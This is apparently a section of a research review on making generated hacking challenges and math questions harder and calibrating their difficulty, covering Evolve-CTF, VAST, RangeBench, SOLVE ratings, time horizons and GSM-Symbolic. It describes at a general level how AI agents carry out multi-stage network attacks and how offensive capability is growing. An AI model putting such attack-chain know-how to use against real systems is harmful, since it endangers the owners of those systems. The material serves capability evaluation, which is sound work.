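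With so few families, the error bars may be wrong. Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and one of its examples has only 20 questions. When questions come in families, the number of families matters more than the number of questions. The method's 95% interval for the school test with ten templates, roughly 30% to 90%, may therefore be unreliable.

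## Whether rewritten versions of a hacking challenge stay equally hard

A program can also create a family of challenges by rewriting an existing one without changing its weakness or solution. Honarvar and colleagues built a tool, Evolve-CTF, that does this for challenges written in Python. Some of the rewritten versions were far harder than others, so testers who know how often models solve the original may not be able to predict how often they will solve a rewritten version.

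### How Evolve-CTF rewrites a challenge

One of the originals, Dynastic, gives the solver a short program and a message it has encrypted. The program shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message. The solver has to work out this rule from the code and shift the letters back to read the flag.

Evolve-CTF changes how the program looks without changing what it does. It can rename variables and functions, using other programming terms or random strings in several alphabets. It can also insert loops, "if" statements, functions or comments. The inserted code either never runs or has no effect on the result, and some of the comments are misleading. Another option mixes all four kinds of insertion but uses fewer of each, so the file doesn't become much longer than with one kind. Evolve-CTF can also pass the file through PyObfuscator, a separate program that renames everything,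 encrypts the text strings and compresses the code into an unreadable block.

A family contains every combination of these choices. The names are either original or new, the file has one of the five types of insertion or none, and it is either obfuscated or not. This gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 instances, including the original.

Evolve-CTF uses the original challenge's known solution to check that an instance is still solvable. Like the checks in AutoCTF, this catches broken instances but doesn't measure how hard the others are.

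Honarvar and colleagues made families from 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode, a benchmark whose hacking tasks come from picoCTF. In three, the solver has to write a program to decrypt something. In ten, the solver has to change the supplied code or work something out from it. The other three only require running a supplied program.

### How much the solve rates changed

The researchers tested nine models from 2025, four of which they also ran with a high reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each of the 384 instances five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. The table shows some of the solve rates for instances without obfuscation, each based on 1,040 runs.

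| Insertion | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| All four kinds | 64.0% | 55.7% |

Renaming alone led to only about seven fewer solves in 1,040 runs. A single kind of insertion also lowered the solve rate only slightly. With the original names, loops were the hardest and comments the easiest, with "if" statements and functions in between. Combining all four kinds lowered the solve rate by 34 points, more than the sum of the four separate drops (at most 28 points), even though the combined version used fewer insertions of each kind.

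Honarvar and colleagues conclude that models are highly robust to renaming, but the models are less robust when the code has other changes too. Renaming lowered the solve rate by about 7 points in files with inserted loops and by about 8 in files with all four kinds of insertion, possibly because descriptive names help a model tell the original code from the insertions.

Obfuscation had by far the largest effect. Solve rates for the 12 types of obfuscated instance ranged from 22.9% to 28.8%, and these rates overstate how well models handled obfuscation. Three families only require running a program, which their prompts suggest doing, and nearly every model solved every instance in them, obfuscated or not. If models solved all their runs on these three families, they solved only about 5% to 12% of obfuscated instances in the other 13. The same calculation lowers the rate for the combined insertions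 from 64% to 56%, or from 56% to 45% when they are combined with new names.

Honarvar and colleagues recommend dropping the three trivial challenges from tests of current models. Rewriting made some of the other challenges more useful for comparing models, because nearly every model solved the originals but some struggled with the combined insertions. Overall differences between models were still modest. Only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly ahead and only Magistral Medium clearly behind, and the high reasoning setting made little difference.

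### Why the same solution can be harder to find

Evolve-CTF is a form of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in 1998 as a way to create new software tests from existing ones. The tester changes a program's input in a way that should have a known effect on its output. For example, a tester may not know the length of the shortest footpath between two villages, but a route planner should give the same length in both directions, and has a fault if it doesn't. In Evolve-CTF, the rewriting doesn't change the flag, so a model that recovers the flag from the original should also recover it from the rewritten version.

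When a model fails a rewritten challenge, the failure is harder to interpret than a route planner's, because the model might also have failed a second attempt at the original, or the rewritten version may be harder. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) says a rewrite preserves a program's behavior if, for every possible input, both versions return the same value or raise the same error, and have the same effects on the outside world. This definition doesn't require the two versions to be equally easy to read.

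The three trivial families stayed trivial because the solver only has to run the program, and the rewriting guarantees that it behaves as before. In the other 13 families, the solver has to read or edit the code, which the rewriting changed.

The models also made about twice as many tool calls on the challenges with combined insertions as on the originals. In total, they made 4,440 calls on the originals, 4,535 on the renamed versions and 8,776 on those with combined insertions, which is about four calls per run on the originals and eight with combined insertions. Much of the increase came from grep, which searches files for a piece of text. Models used it 1,786 times on the challenges with combined insertions, but it wasn't among their ten most common tools on the originals.

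A fall in the solve rate from 98% to 64% corresponds to an increase in difficulty of about 3.3 units on the Rasch scale. This figure is rough because it pools different models and challenges, but it is more than nine times the standard deviation of 0.35 within families in the children's puzzle test, whose designers wanted each family's puzzles to be equally hard. Honarvar and colleagues wanted difficulty to vary within a family, and they contrast Evolve-CTF with Turbulence, an earlier test of code-writing models by some of the same researchers. Testers who want comparable scores need a test more like Turbulence, because its related problems have different solutions but similar difficulty.

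### Whether a larger budget would help

In Evolve-CTF, 97.9% of failed runs ended because the model reached the 200,000-token limit. Another 1.1% ended after three wrong flags, and 1% reached InterCode's limit of 50 messages. Honarvar and colleagues infer that the rewriting made models work harder but didn't usually lead them to wrong answers.

In one attempt at an obfuscated challenge, DeepSeek V3.2 decompressed the code and eventually found the flag. In another attempt at the same challenge, a small mistake in its first command stopped the decompression from working. The model then used tokens trying to install software it didn't need, and it ran out of tokens while apparently on course to solve the challenge.

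Two versions of a challenge can look equally hard under one token budget but not under another. Suppose a model usually needs 50,000 tokens to solve a challenge and 150,000 to solve a rewritten version. With a limit of 200,000, it will usually solve both, so they will look equally hard, but with a limit of 100,000 it will usually solve only the original. Reporting only solve rates will hide the difference at the higher limit and may exaggerate it at the lower one.

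Honarvar and colleagues didn't try a larger token limit, and a model that runs out of tokens may not have been close to a solution. In the tests by Benkraouda and colleagues, half of the 852 failed runs ended when the model used up its budget. When they retried some of the failures with a budget of $5 per challenge instead of $3, Opus 4.7 succeeded on only 14% of 28 and GPT-5 on 10% of 29. They conclude that the models lacked competence rather than resources. But those challenges were in their original form, and some may have been too hard. The models in Evolve-CTF had nearly always solved the originals, so extra tokens seem more likely to have helped them.

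Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested newer models and got a different result. Agents had to find known flaws in real open-source software and prove each one by producing an input that crashed the program. The researchers used a language model to rewrite the software with changes programmers often make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. They then checked that the rewritten software still contained the flaw and passed its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate fell from 63.3% on the originals to an average of 36.8% on the rewritten versions.

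A larger budget didn't close this gap. Zhu and colleagues took six of the most damaging kinds of rewriting and raised the limit from $2 to $4 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate on those versions rose to only about 42%, and doubling the limit again didn't raise it further. In 80% of the 109 failed runs they examined, the agent stopped on its own with an input that didn't work. The other 20% used up the budget.

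The rules of the two tests may explain why the models failed in different ways. In Evolve-CTF, agents could run the code and see whether a flag appeared. Zhu and colleagues told their agents to read the code without running it, so an agent couldn't check its answer and had little reason to keep going once it had a plausible one. The software in their test was also much larger than a typical Evolve-CTF challenge, which gave agents more chances to follow a false lead.

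Renaming also had very different effects in the two tests. It barely mattered in Evolve-CTF, but in the other test it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate from 63.3% to 30.0%. The language model that did the renaming chose names to suit the surrounding code, and Zhu and colleagues found these more misleading than names chosen by fixed rules.

The same change can also affect models differently. One kind of rewriting cut GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate by more than half but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.7% to 26.7%. The increase could easily be chance, since, judging by the percentages, each version had only about 30 runs. If such differences are real, the versions in a family can't be ranked by difficulty in a single order that holds for every model.

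### What the results show about memorization

Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that models could already solve, because a family made from a challenge that no model can solve would reveal little. But small changes in difficulty are hard to see when nearly every run succeeds. On the Rasch scale, the fall in solve rate from 98.0% to 97.3% after renaming is about 0.3 units of difficulty. The same change in difficulty would lower a solve rate of 50% to about 42%. The fall could also be due to chance, so the experiment can't show whether renaming would matter for harder challenges.

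Choosing challenges this way can also make rewriting look more harmful than it is. Some originals may have happened to be worded or laid out in a way that made them easy for models, and any other version would tend to be harder. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem because they chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve in their original form. They therefore repeated the test on eight randomly selected tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, about as much as in the first test, so their selection method probably doesn't explain their main result.

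The renaming result in Evolve-CTF is evidence only against models having recognized the challenges by the names in the code. If they had, new names should have hurt their performance more. Models could still have recognized a challenge from its prompt or any separate data files, which stayed the same, and recalled the method. Every instance of a family also had the same flag, so rewriting the code does not protect against a memorized flag.

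Models rarely solved the obfuscated instances outside the three trivial families, which is some evidence that they weren't relying on memorized flags. A model that had memorized the flag could have submitted it without reading the code, and it had three attempts. Some models may still have memorized a flag but not submitted it.

Benkraouda and colleagues changed the text accompanying reverse-engineering challenges but left the programs unchanged. They renamed each challenge in one test and reworded its description in another, making the changes by hand so that the meaning stayed the same. Each of three models then retried only the challenges it had solved the first time. The table shows how many percentage points each model's solve rate on those challenges fell.

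| Model | picoCTF, new name | picoCTF, reworded | NYU, new name | NYU, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Codex | 5 | 5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 30.0 | 25.0 |

Benkraouda and colleagues interpret the losses on the NYU challenges as a sign that models rely partly on surface cues. But the models had, by definition, solved all of these challenges in the first run, so their scores could only stay the same or fall. Each model made only one attempt at each version, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how much results vary between attempts.

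Chance alone could produce losses of this size. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of ten challenges and a 30% chance of solving each of another ten. It will solve about 12 of the 20 on its first attempt. If it then retries those 12 unchanged, it will solve about nine, a loss of 25%. Losses from chance would be smaller on an easy set such as picoCTF, where models solve most challenges reliably. To separate chance from the effect of the new wording, the researchers would have had to rerun the unchanged challenges too.

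Renaming a challenge may also make it harder for reasons unrelated to memory. One NYU challenge is called "whataxor", apparently after the XOR encryption method, so renaming it could remove a useful hint as well as anything that might trigger a memory. The losses also don't match the evidence of flag recall, which was higher on picoCTF even though the changes hardly mattered there. The safest conclusion is that models kept most of their solves, since chance and lost hints would both make the effect of memorization look larger than it is.

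Mahmud and colleagues' experiment has the control that this one lacks, although it tested agents that repair software rather than hack it. For each of 54 tasks, they ran an agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 different rewritten versions. They tested four models, each in two harnesses, and analyzed two benchmarks separately, which gave 16 comparisons. The solve rate was lower on the rewritten code in 13 of them, but only six of these drops were too large to attribute to chance, and the largest was 6.7 percentage points.

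A few tasks accounted for much of the effect, and three of them contributed about two-thirds of the largest fall. The average loss for a set of rewritten tasks can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them. Even 20 runs per version, far more than most tests of hacking agents use, were too few to measure the effect on a single task precisely, because differences under about 25 points could plausibly be due to chance.

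On one of the two benchmarks, rewriting the challenges also raised the cost of successful runs in every comparison, by as much as 23%, although solve rates often barely changed. Mahmud and colleagues found that agents took in more text at each step, probably because the files were longer.

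## Setting and calibrating the difficulty of generated challenges

A designer who wants both easy and hard challenges has to make some harder on purpose, for example by requiring several extra actions before the solver can reach the flaw. The designer also has to calibrate the challenges, which means placing each version on a common scale. Designers of generated hacking challenges have made more progress on adding difficulty than on calibrating it. Evolve-CTF's insertions made challenges harder, but its developers could only find out how much harder by having models try them.

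### Adding difficulty in steps

The generator VAST keeps a challenge's weakness separate from its workflow. The weakness might be a missing check that lets one customer read another's records. The workflow is the series of actions the service requires before anyone can reach the weakness. VAST can leave the weakness unchanged and add to the workflow in six steps, each including the earlier ones. Wan tried all six with two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, on four topics, each of which is one weakness in a particular software and business setting.

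| Step | What the service adds | Stages in a successful attack | Solved (two models, four topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | Nothing | 1 | 7 of 8 |
| P1 | A code that must accompany certain requests | 2 | 7 of 8 |
| P2 | A new record that has to match the target record in three ways | 3 | 1 of 8 |
| P3 | A draft that the user has to open, change and finalize | 6 | 0 of 8 |
| P4 | Cancellation of the draft after a violation of the rules | 6 | 0 of 8 |
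| L7 | Nothing more | 6 | 0 of 8 |

The six labels cover only five levels, because P4 and L7 make the same demands on the solver. They differ only in how VAST checks the instance.

The full workflow makes challenges harder. In a separate test of nine topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved seven at BASE and none at P4. If the workflow made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about 1.6% of the time. Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3 then attempted the nine P4 versions with up to 500 turns and no limit on requests, and each solved one. In all 16 failed runs, the models stopped on their own before reaching the turn limit.

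The evidence about individual steps is much weaker. In the four-topic test, Wan found no statistically significant difference between any two neighboring steps for either model, but four topics were too few for any difference to be significant. Even if a model had solved all four topics at one step and none at the next, a difference that large would arise by chance 12.5% of the time, well above the usual 5% limit. The test also can't show whether P4 is harder than P3, because both models failed everything from P3 up. Wan says the labels of the top steps are "not independently calibrated difficulty levels".

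### What VAST's checks missed

VAST runs four checks on an instance. An ordinary user must be able to use the service without seeing anything secret. A known attack must succeed. Attempts that leave out a required action must fail. Finally, when VAST switches on a fix for the weakness, the known attack must stop working while ordinary use continues.

VAST originally had 88 topics and 1,597 instances, and its records showed that every instance had passed its checks. Wan then inspected the code of 12 topics line by line and withdrew seven. One was supposed to involve Kerberos, a protocol for logging in to company networks, but its program only looked up an arbitrary string. Another issued proof that the attacker had run a command as administrator, although the program never ran one. These topics had passed because the known attacks worked on them, but the attacks didn't exercise the weakness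 that each topic was supposed to contain.

Wan kept the other five topics but described them as simplified models of the systems they were meant to represent, so none of the 12 topics fully matched its original description. The 12 were later additions that tried to imitate more complicated systems, and simpler topics may well be more faithful. But the other 76 received only an automated scan, which confirms that the expected kinds of code are present but not that an attack uses them.

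After the withdrawals, 81 topics and 1,387 instances remained. Wan repeated the four checks on 359 instances, one for each available combination of topic and step, and all passed three times. Wan didn't recheck the other 1,028, which are variants made with different seeds. Most are probably fine, but testing one seed per topic would usually miss a rare fault like picoCTF's unencrypted message.

Wan also warns against "skin-swapping", which means counting a challenge as a new kind when only its setting has changed. Ten of the 81 topics share a template for the same access flaw and differ in the type of business. VAST counts a change of industry terms as a new instance, not a new family. It can also change an instance's surface identifiers at every reset, but Wan doesn't report how many configurations the resets can produce.

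### Skill or missing information

A challenge can be hard because it requires skill or because the solver lacks a necessary fact. Wan's experiment helps separate the two causes by giving the same three models different prompts. It used 30 instances, one for each of ten topics at steps P2, P3 and P4. Without a hint, the models had only the service's catalog, which lists the service's addresses and the names of its data fields. A general hint told them where in the catalog to look and what kinds of requirements to expect. A full guide explained the sequence of actions.

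| Prompt | P2 | P3 | P4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 5 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 12 of 90 |
| General hint | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 14 of 90 |
| Full guide | 26 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 76 of 90 |

With the full guide, the three steps were almost equally easy, so the extra actions at P3 and P4 caused little trouble once the models knew what they were. P3 and P4 were hard mainly because the models had to work out the procedure.

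Working out an undocumented procedure is a real hacking skill, provided that the solver can find the necessary information. The 12 successes without a hint show that solvers could find it in some instances. For the others, Wan cautions that a visible address doesn't prove that a solver can discover every required action. If people could solve the instances with only the catalog, that would be good evidence that the steps measure skill.

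Given no hint, Grok 4.7 stopped before sending any requests in 13 of its 30 attempts. It did the same in another 13 attempts with the general hint. These runs count as failures but provide no information about how difficult the challenges are.

In one of Wan's additional experiments, missing information made the challenge mostly a test of whether a model could guess a name. In a system that passes jobs to background programs, the attacker needed the name of one program that the service didn't list. Three models made six attempts each and failed every time, with 67 different guesses between them. When the service listed the name, all 18 attempts succeeded, in four to six turns.

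A designer also can't assume that a step that makes one challenge much harder will do the same to another. This system was one of six that Wan built separately from the main benchmark. Across the six, the models solved 38 of 54 instances without added requirements and 36 of 54 with them. Two of the systems had clearer instructions of their own, which may partly explain why the added requirements made so little difference.

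### Attacks that cross several machines

Designers can also make a challenge harder by lengthening the attack. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that joins known vulnerabilities into attacks on simulated company networks. The attacker breaks into one machine, uses it to reach a second, and uses the second to reach a third.

The system that produced the benchmark RangeBench started with single vulnerable programs. An AI agent attacked each one and recorded what the attack required and what it gave the attacker, such as the ability to read files or run commands. Another agent then looked for chains in which each attack provides what the next one needs. An attack that only reveals files, for example, can't lead to one that requires running commands. This step reduced 23,789 proposed combinations to 1,840 candidates. An agent with instructions for the individual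 attacks then tried to complete each candidate from beginning to end, and the 1,148 it completed became the benchmark.

Requiring an agent to complete the whole attack is a much stricter check than starting the machines and seeing whether they run. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 passed the basic checks, but the agent could complete the attack on only 120.

The procedure also probably makes the benchmark easier. The checking agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro, so RangeBench leaves out any network that this model couldn't attack successfully even with instructions. When a stronger model, Kimi K3, retried 150 of the rejected networks, it completed 12. RangeBench therefore excludes some solvable networks, and these are probably harder than average.

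RangeBench has 287 different chains, each placed in networks of four sizes. A hidden target on each of the three machines records how far the attacker got. Jiang and colleagues tested four models with up to 300 turns and one hour per run. The best, Kimi K3, reached the first target in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. The weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached the first in 44.3% and the third in 23.5%.

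A longer chain of machines is harder to complete even if the later machines are no harder than the first. A model with a 73.8% chance on each of three unrelated machines would complete all three only 40% of the time. Kimi K3 did better than that. After reaching one target, it reached the next about 87% of the time. This doesn't prove that the later machines were easier, because the runs that got past the first machine were probably on the networks that suited the model best. Jiang and colleagues describe the decline in success as a gap between breaking in and sustaining an attack, but the results don't show that sustaining an attack takes a separate skill.

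The network's size had a smaller effect. Each model's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points between the smallest networks, with about 7 visible machines, and the largest, with about 50. On the Rasch scale, difficulty rose by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 units for all four models. Because the effect is so consistent, a designer could use network size to adjust difficulty by a fairly predictable amount. However, two of the models typically took an hour or slightly more on the largest networks, so many of their runs probably ran out of time, and size might matter less with a longer limit.

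Information mattered more than size, as it did in VAST. Jiang and colleagues tested the models with three levels of information: the entry address and objective; those plus a map of the network; and all of that plus the names of the vulnerabilities and any passwords needed. Kimi K3 completed 15.4%, 20.1% and 55.7% of attacks, respectively. The last increase equals about 1.6 units on the Rasch scale. Some of it may come from memory, because the vulnerabilities are public and a model given a vulnerability's name may recall how to exploit it.

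### First solve times and expert ratings

None of these adjustments places a challenge on a scale that other tests share. *Cybench* (2024) took its scale from human contests. For each of its 40 tasks, it reports the first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

First solve times are a poor measure of difficulty, even though they come from real attempts. *Introducing SOLVE*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, points out that teams choose which challenges to attempt first. They may leave an easy one until later because it is worth few points or was released while they were asleep. Some solutions also take a long time to run. Times from different contests aren't comparable either, because some contests attract stronger teams. Cybench combines challenges from four contests, one with 4,493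 teams and another with 831.

First-solve times are even less suitable for generated challenges, because nobody has competed on a new instance. An organizer could hold a contest with a few instances of a template, but the times would apply to the rest only if all the instances were equally hard.

Irregular's alternative, SOLVE, relies on expert judgment. An expert who knows the solution answers questions about a challenge, such as how much code there is to read and how complicated the flaw is. A formula turns the answers into four scores from 0 to 10. Three rate how difficult it is to read the code, find the flaw and exploit it, and the fourth rates the specialist knowledge required. The overall score is close to the highest of the four. Irregular suggests that a newcomer can solve challenges rated below 4, while those rated 9 or more usually require the best researchers.

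Irregular compared SOLVE ratings with results for 16 challenges from a 2023 Australian contest. The ratings explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in first solve times, both on logarithmic scales. These are good results, since the two contest measures explained only 88% of the variation in each other. But 16 challenges is a small sample, and Irregular selected them. The study also covered only one contest, so it can't test whether SOLVE works across contests, which is supposed to be its main advantage over a label such as "easy" or "hard".

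SOLVE also doesn't account well for some of the changes that generators make. Irregular acknowledges that its code readability score has too little effect on the result, yet making code unreadable had by far the largest effect on models in Evolve-CTF. Experts may also disagree about a rating, and Irregular doesn't know whether the same things are hard for people and AI models. An expert could rate a template once instead of every instance, but that rating wouldn't measure how much difficulty varies within the family.

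For longer attacks, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an extended version of SOLVE that rates each step of an operation for skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection. The hardest part again has the most influence, and two skills rated 3.0 in the same step combine to give 3.7, not 6. Irregular based this rule on its definition of the scale, on which each point represents a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, and didn't estimate it from solvers' results. The ratings still refer to difficulty for humans, because difficulty for models is less well established.

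Difficulty ratings can help testers describe models' progress. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best models solved almost none of the hard challenges until mid-2025 and about 60% by late fall. But the harnesses changed too, so better harnesses may account for part of the increase.

### Time horizons

Researchers often express a task's difficulty as the time it takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, introduced a method that turns these times into a score for a model. Researchers estimate how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, then find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon.

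Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the method to five sets of hacking tasks, which range from half a second to 25 hours of expert time. The best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months. This was a rough first attempt. Each model tried each task only once, as the later *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) acknowledges. Peters also used Cybench's first solve times to estimate how long other contest challenges take. A reader pointed out online that these are the fastest team's times, not a typical expert's, and Peters agreed that this could have made the horizons much too short.

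Lyptus Research later tested ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI uses a stricter standard, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take.

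AISI's tasks soon became too easy. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A time horizon therefore depends on the token budget as well as the model. In other tests with Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those in typical evaluations.

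Human completion times are easier to understand than a SOLVE score or a number on the Rasch scale, but they are expensive to collect. They also measure difficulty for AI models well only if tasks that take people longer are harder for the models, which isn't always true.

### Predicting difficulty for AI models

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption by applying an item response model to METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks in 79 families. Their statistical model is a version of the Rasch model that predicts each task's difficulty from the time humans take, then allows for differences between families and between tasks within a family. Geerlings and colleagues used much the same structure for children's picture puzzles, but predicted difficulty from the number of shapes and changes.

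Difficulty generally rose with the time humans needed, but it barely changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's method assumes that each tenfold increase adds the same amount of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, their predictions for held-out families improved on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

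Hacking tasks may have flat stretches, where longer tasks are barely harder, in different places, or may have none. If they have one, models' time horizons could grow quickly while they cross it, even if their ability improves at a steady rate.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts add less information than they seem to. If the chance of success had depended only on human time and the AI model, and attempts had otherwise been independent, about 60% of sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so the chance of success also depends heavily on the particular combination of model and task.

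The time a task takes humans isn't always a useful predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study that found only a weak relationship between the two on video-understanding tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks with an item response model, without converting the result into human time. This makes it easier to include different kinds of tasks, but its scores are harder to interpret.

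*Scalable Delphi* (2026) asks panels of language models to estimate how often AI agents will succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, including Cybench, and compares the estimates with published results. To calibrate a challenge generator this way, testers would need accurate estimates for individual templates, not just for an agent's overall success rate.

### Whether anyone has calibrated a generated hacking test

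No developer of a generated hacking benchmark appears to have published the kind of calibration used in educational testing, which would give the average and spread of difficulty for each family of challenges. The AutoCTF contest produced too few solutions for such a calibration.

VAST's main experiments can't show how much a topic's difficulty varies when only the random details change, because Wan ran them almost entirely on instances made with the same seed. They do show how difficulty changes when VAST adds requirements. Evolve-CTF comes closer to what calibration requires, because its developers ran models on many versions of each challenge, but they reported solve rates, not difficulties on a common scale.

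RangeBench has far more instances, but Jiang and colleagues ran each of their four models only once on each instance at each level of information. Four results are far too few to estimate one instance's difficulty. By the rough formula for calibrating school questions, the typical error would be at least one unit on the Rasch scale, more than twice the apparent effect of network size. The results are much better for estimating the average effect of features such as size, because these estimates combine hundreds of chains.

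A shortage of test takers makes difficulty hard to calibrate. The educational studies had hundreds of people or more, whereas Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI models, a large number for this kind of research. Testers can run the same model hundreds of times, but this mostly measures how difficult the challenges are for that model. The result may not apply to the next model, or even to the same model with a larger token budget.

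## Tests with varied questions in mathematics and reasoning

Researchers have tested AI models on generated questions far more often in mathematics than in hacking. Mathematics questions take few resources to run and have answers that a program can check. Models often score lower on new instances than on the published originals, and some researchers have concluded that the models had memorized the originals. Researchers later found other possible causes of the lower scores, all of which could also affect generated hacking challenges.

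### Templates from school mathematics

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates with slots for names and numbers. They set conditions on the slots to keep the questions sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They then generated 50 sets of questions, each with one question from every template. They checked ten questions per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

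They tested 25 models, all now old. Most scored lower on the new instances than on the originals. Changing only the names made little difference to the average score, while changing the numbers lowered it more.

The researchers also made harder versions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. One harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the next also adds a discount on large bills. Another set of questions included an irrelevant clause. In one, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Two models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total.

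| Model | Originals | New instances | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had been in the models' training data, and that the models imitate solution steps they have seen instead of reasoning logically. But a lower score on new instances has at least three possible explanations: the model may have memorized answers to the original questions, the new instances may be harder, or the difference may be due to chance in which questions were in the set.

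### Noise and larger numbers

Scores varied a lot between the 50 sets. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were about 15 percentage points apart, although the templates were the same. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) showed that chance alone would produce about this much variation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found surprising. If a model has an 82% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, independently of the others, its scores on different sets will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The observed figure for Phi-3.5-mini was 3.4. A slightly smaller spread makes sense if the model nearly always gets some templates right, since those add little variation.

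A spread in scores is a problem for testers even when chance can explain it. If two equally good models like Phi-3.5-mini were tested on different sets of questions, their scores would typically differ by about 5 points.

Chance also affects the comparison with the originals, because they are only one set of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini scored 5.9 points higher on the originals than it averaged on the new sets, but it would score that high on about one new set in 25 by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a statistical test that treats the score on the originals as exact, which made nearly all the drops they tested look significant. Ivanova and colleagues used a test that allows for error in both scores, and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new sets and one did significantly better.

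Even these four results are doubtful. Two of them, for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, rely on rows in the original results that list the same score on new instances for two versions of the model. But a test with only 100 original questions would usually miss a real drop of five points. When Ivanova and colleagues analyzed groups of seven models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a model that truly understands a question should answer every version of it correctly, so any variation in its results is evidence that it doesn't. They accepted that the declines aren't significant under their critics' assumptions. Their reply supports the claim that these models were unreliable, but it doesn't show that memorization was the reason.

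The new questions may also have been harder. Ivanova and colleagues looked at the one template printed in the paper, about a child's toys. The original question has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, but the template requires between 100 and 500 toys and at least 85 bouncy balls, so it can't produce the original question. Using a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right in 82.1% of the template's instances, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop, although one template may not be typical. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was less than one point.

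Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new instances. Because errors add up, this difference would lower the score by about 2 points if a question needs four calculations. Gemma 2 9B's score fell by 7.9 points, so arithmetic probably explains some of the drop but not most.

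Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. Their statistical model gave each template its own difficulty, so they compared new instances with the original from the same template. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new questions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

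Długosz and colleagues also varied the instructions. When models had to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic themselves, larger numbers no longer significantly lowered their scores. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral were the only two of the eight models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data. A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, and all 20 models were small and old. But the study shows that the same drop in scores can have different causes in different models.

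### Irrelevant clauses

The drops caused by adding supposedly irrelevant clauses were far too large to be noise, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. It remains unclear whether the clauses were irrelevant, because someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may want the listener to leave them out of the count.

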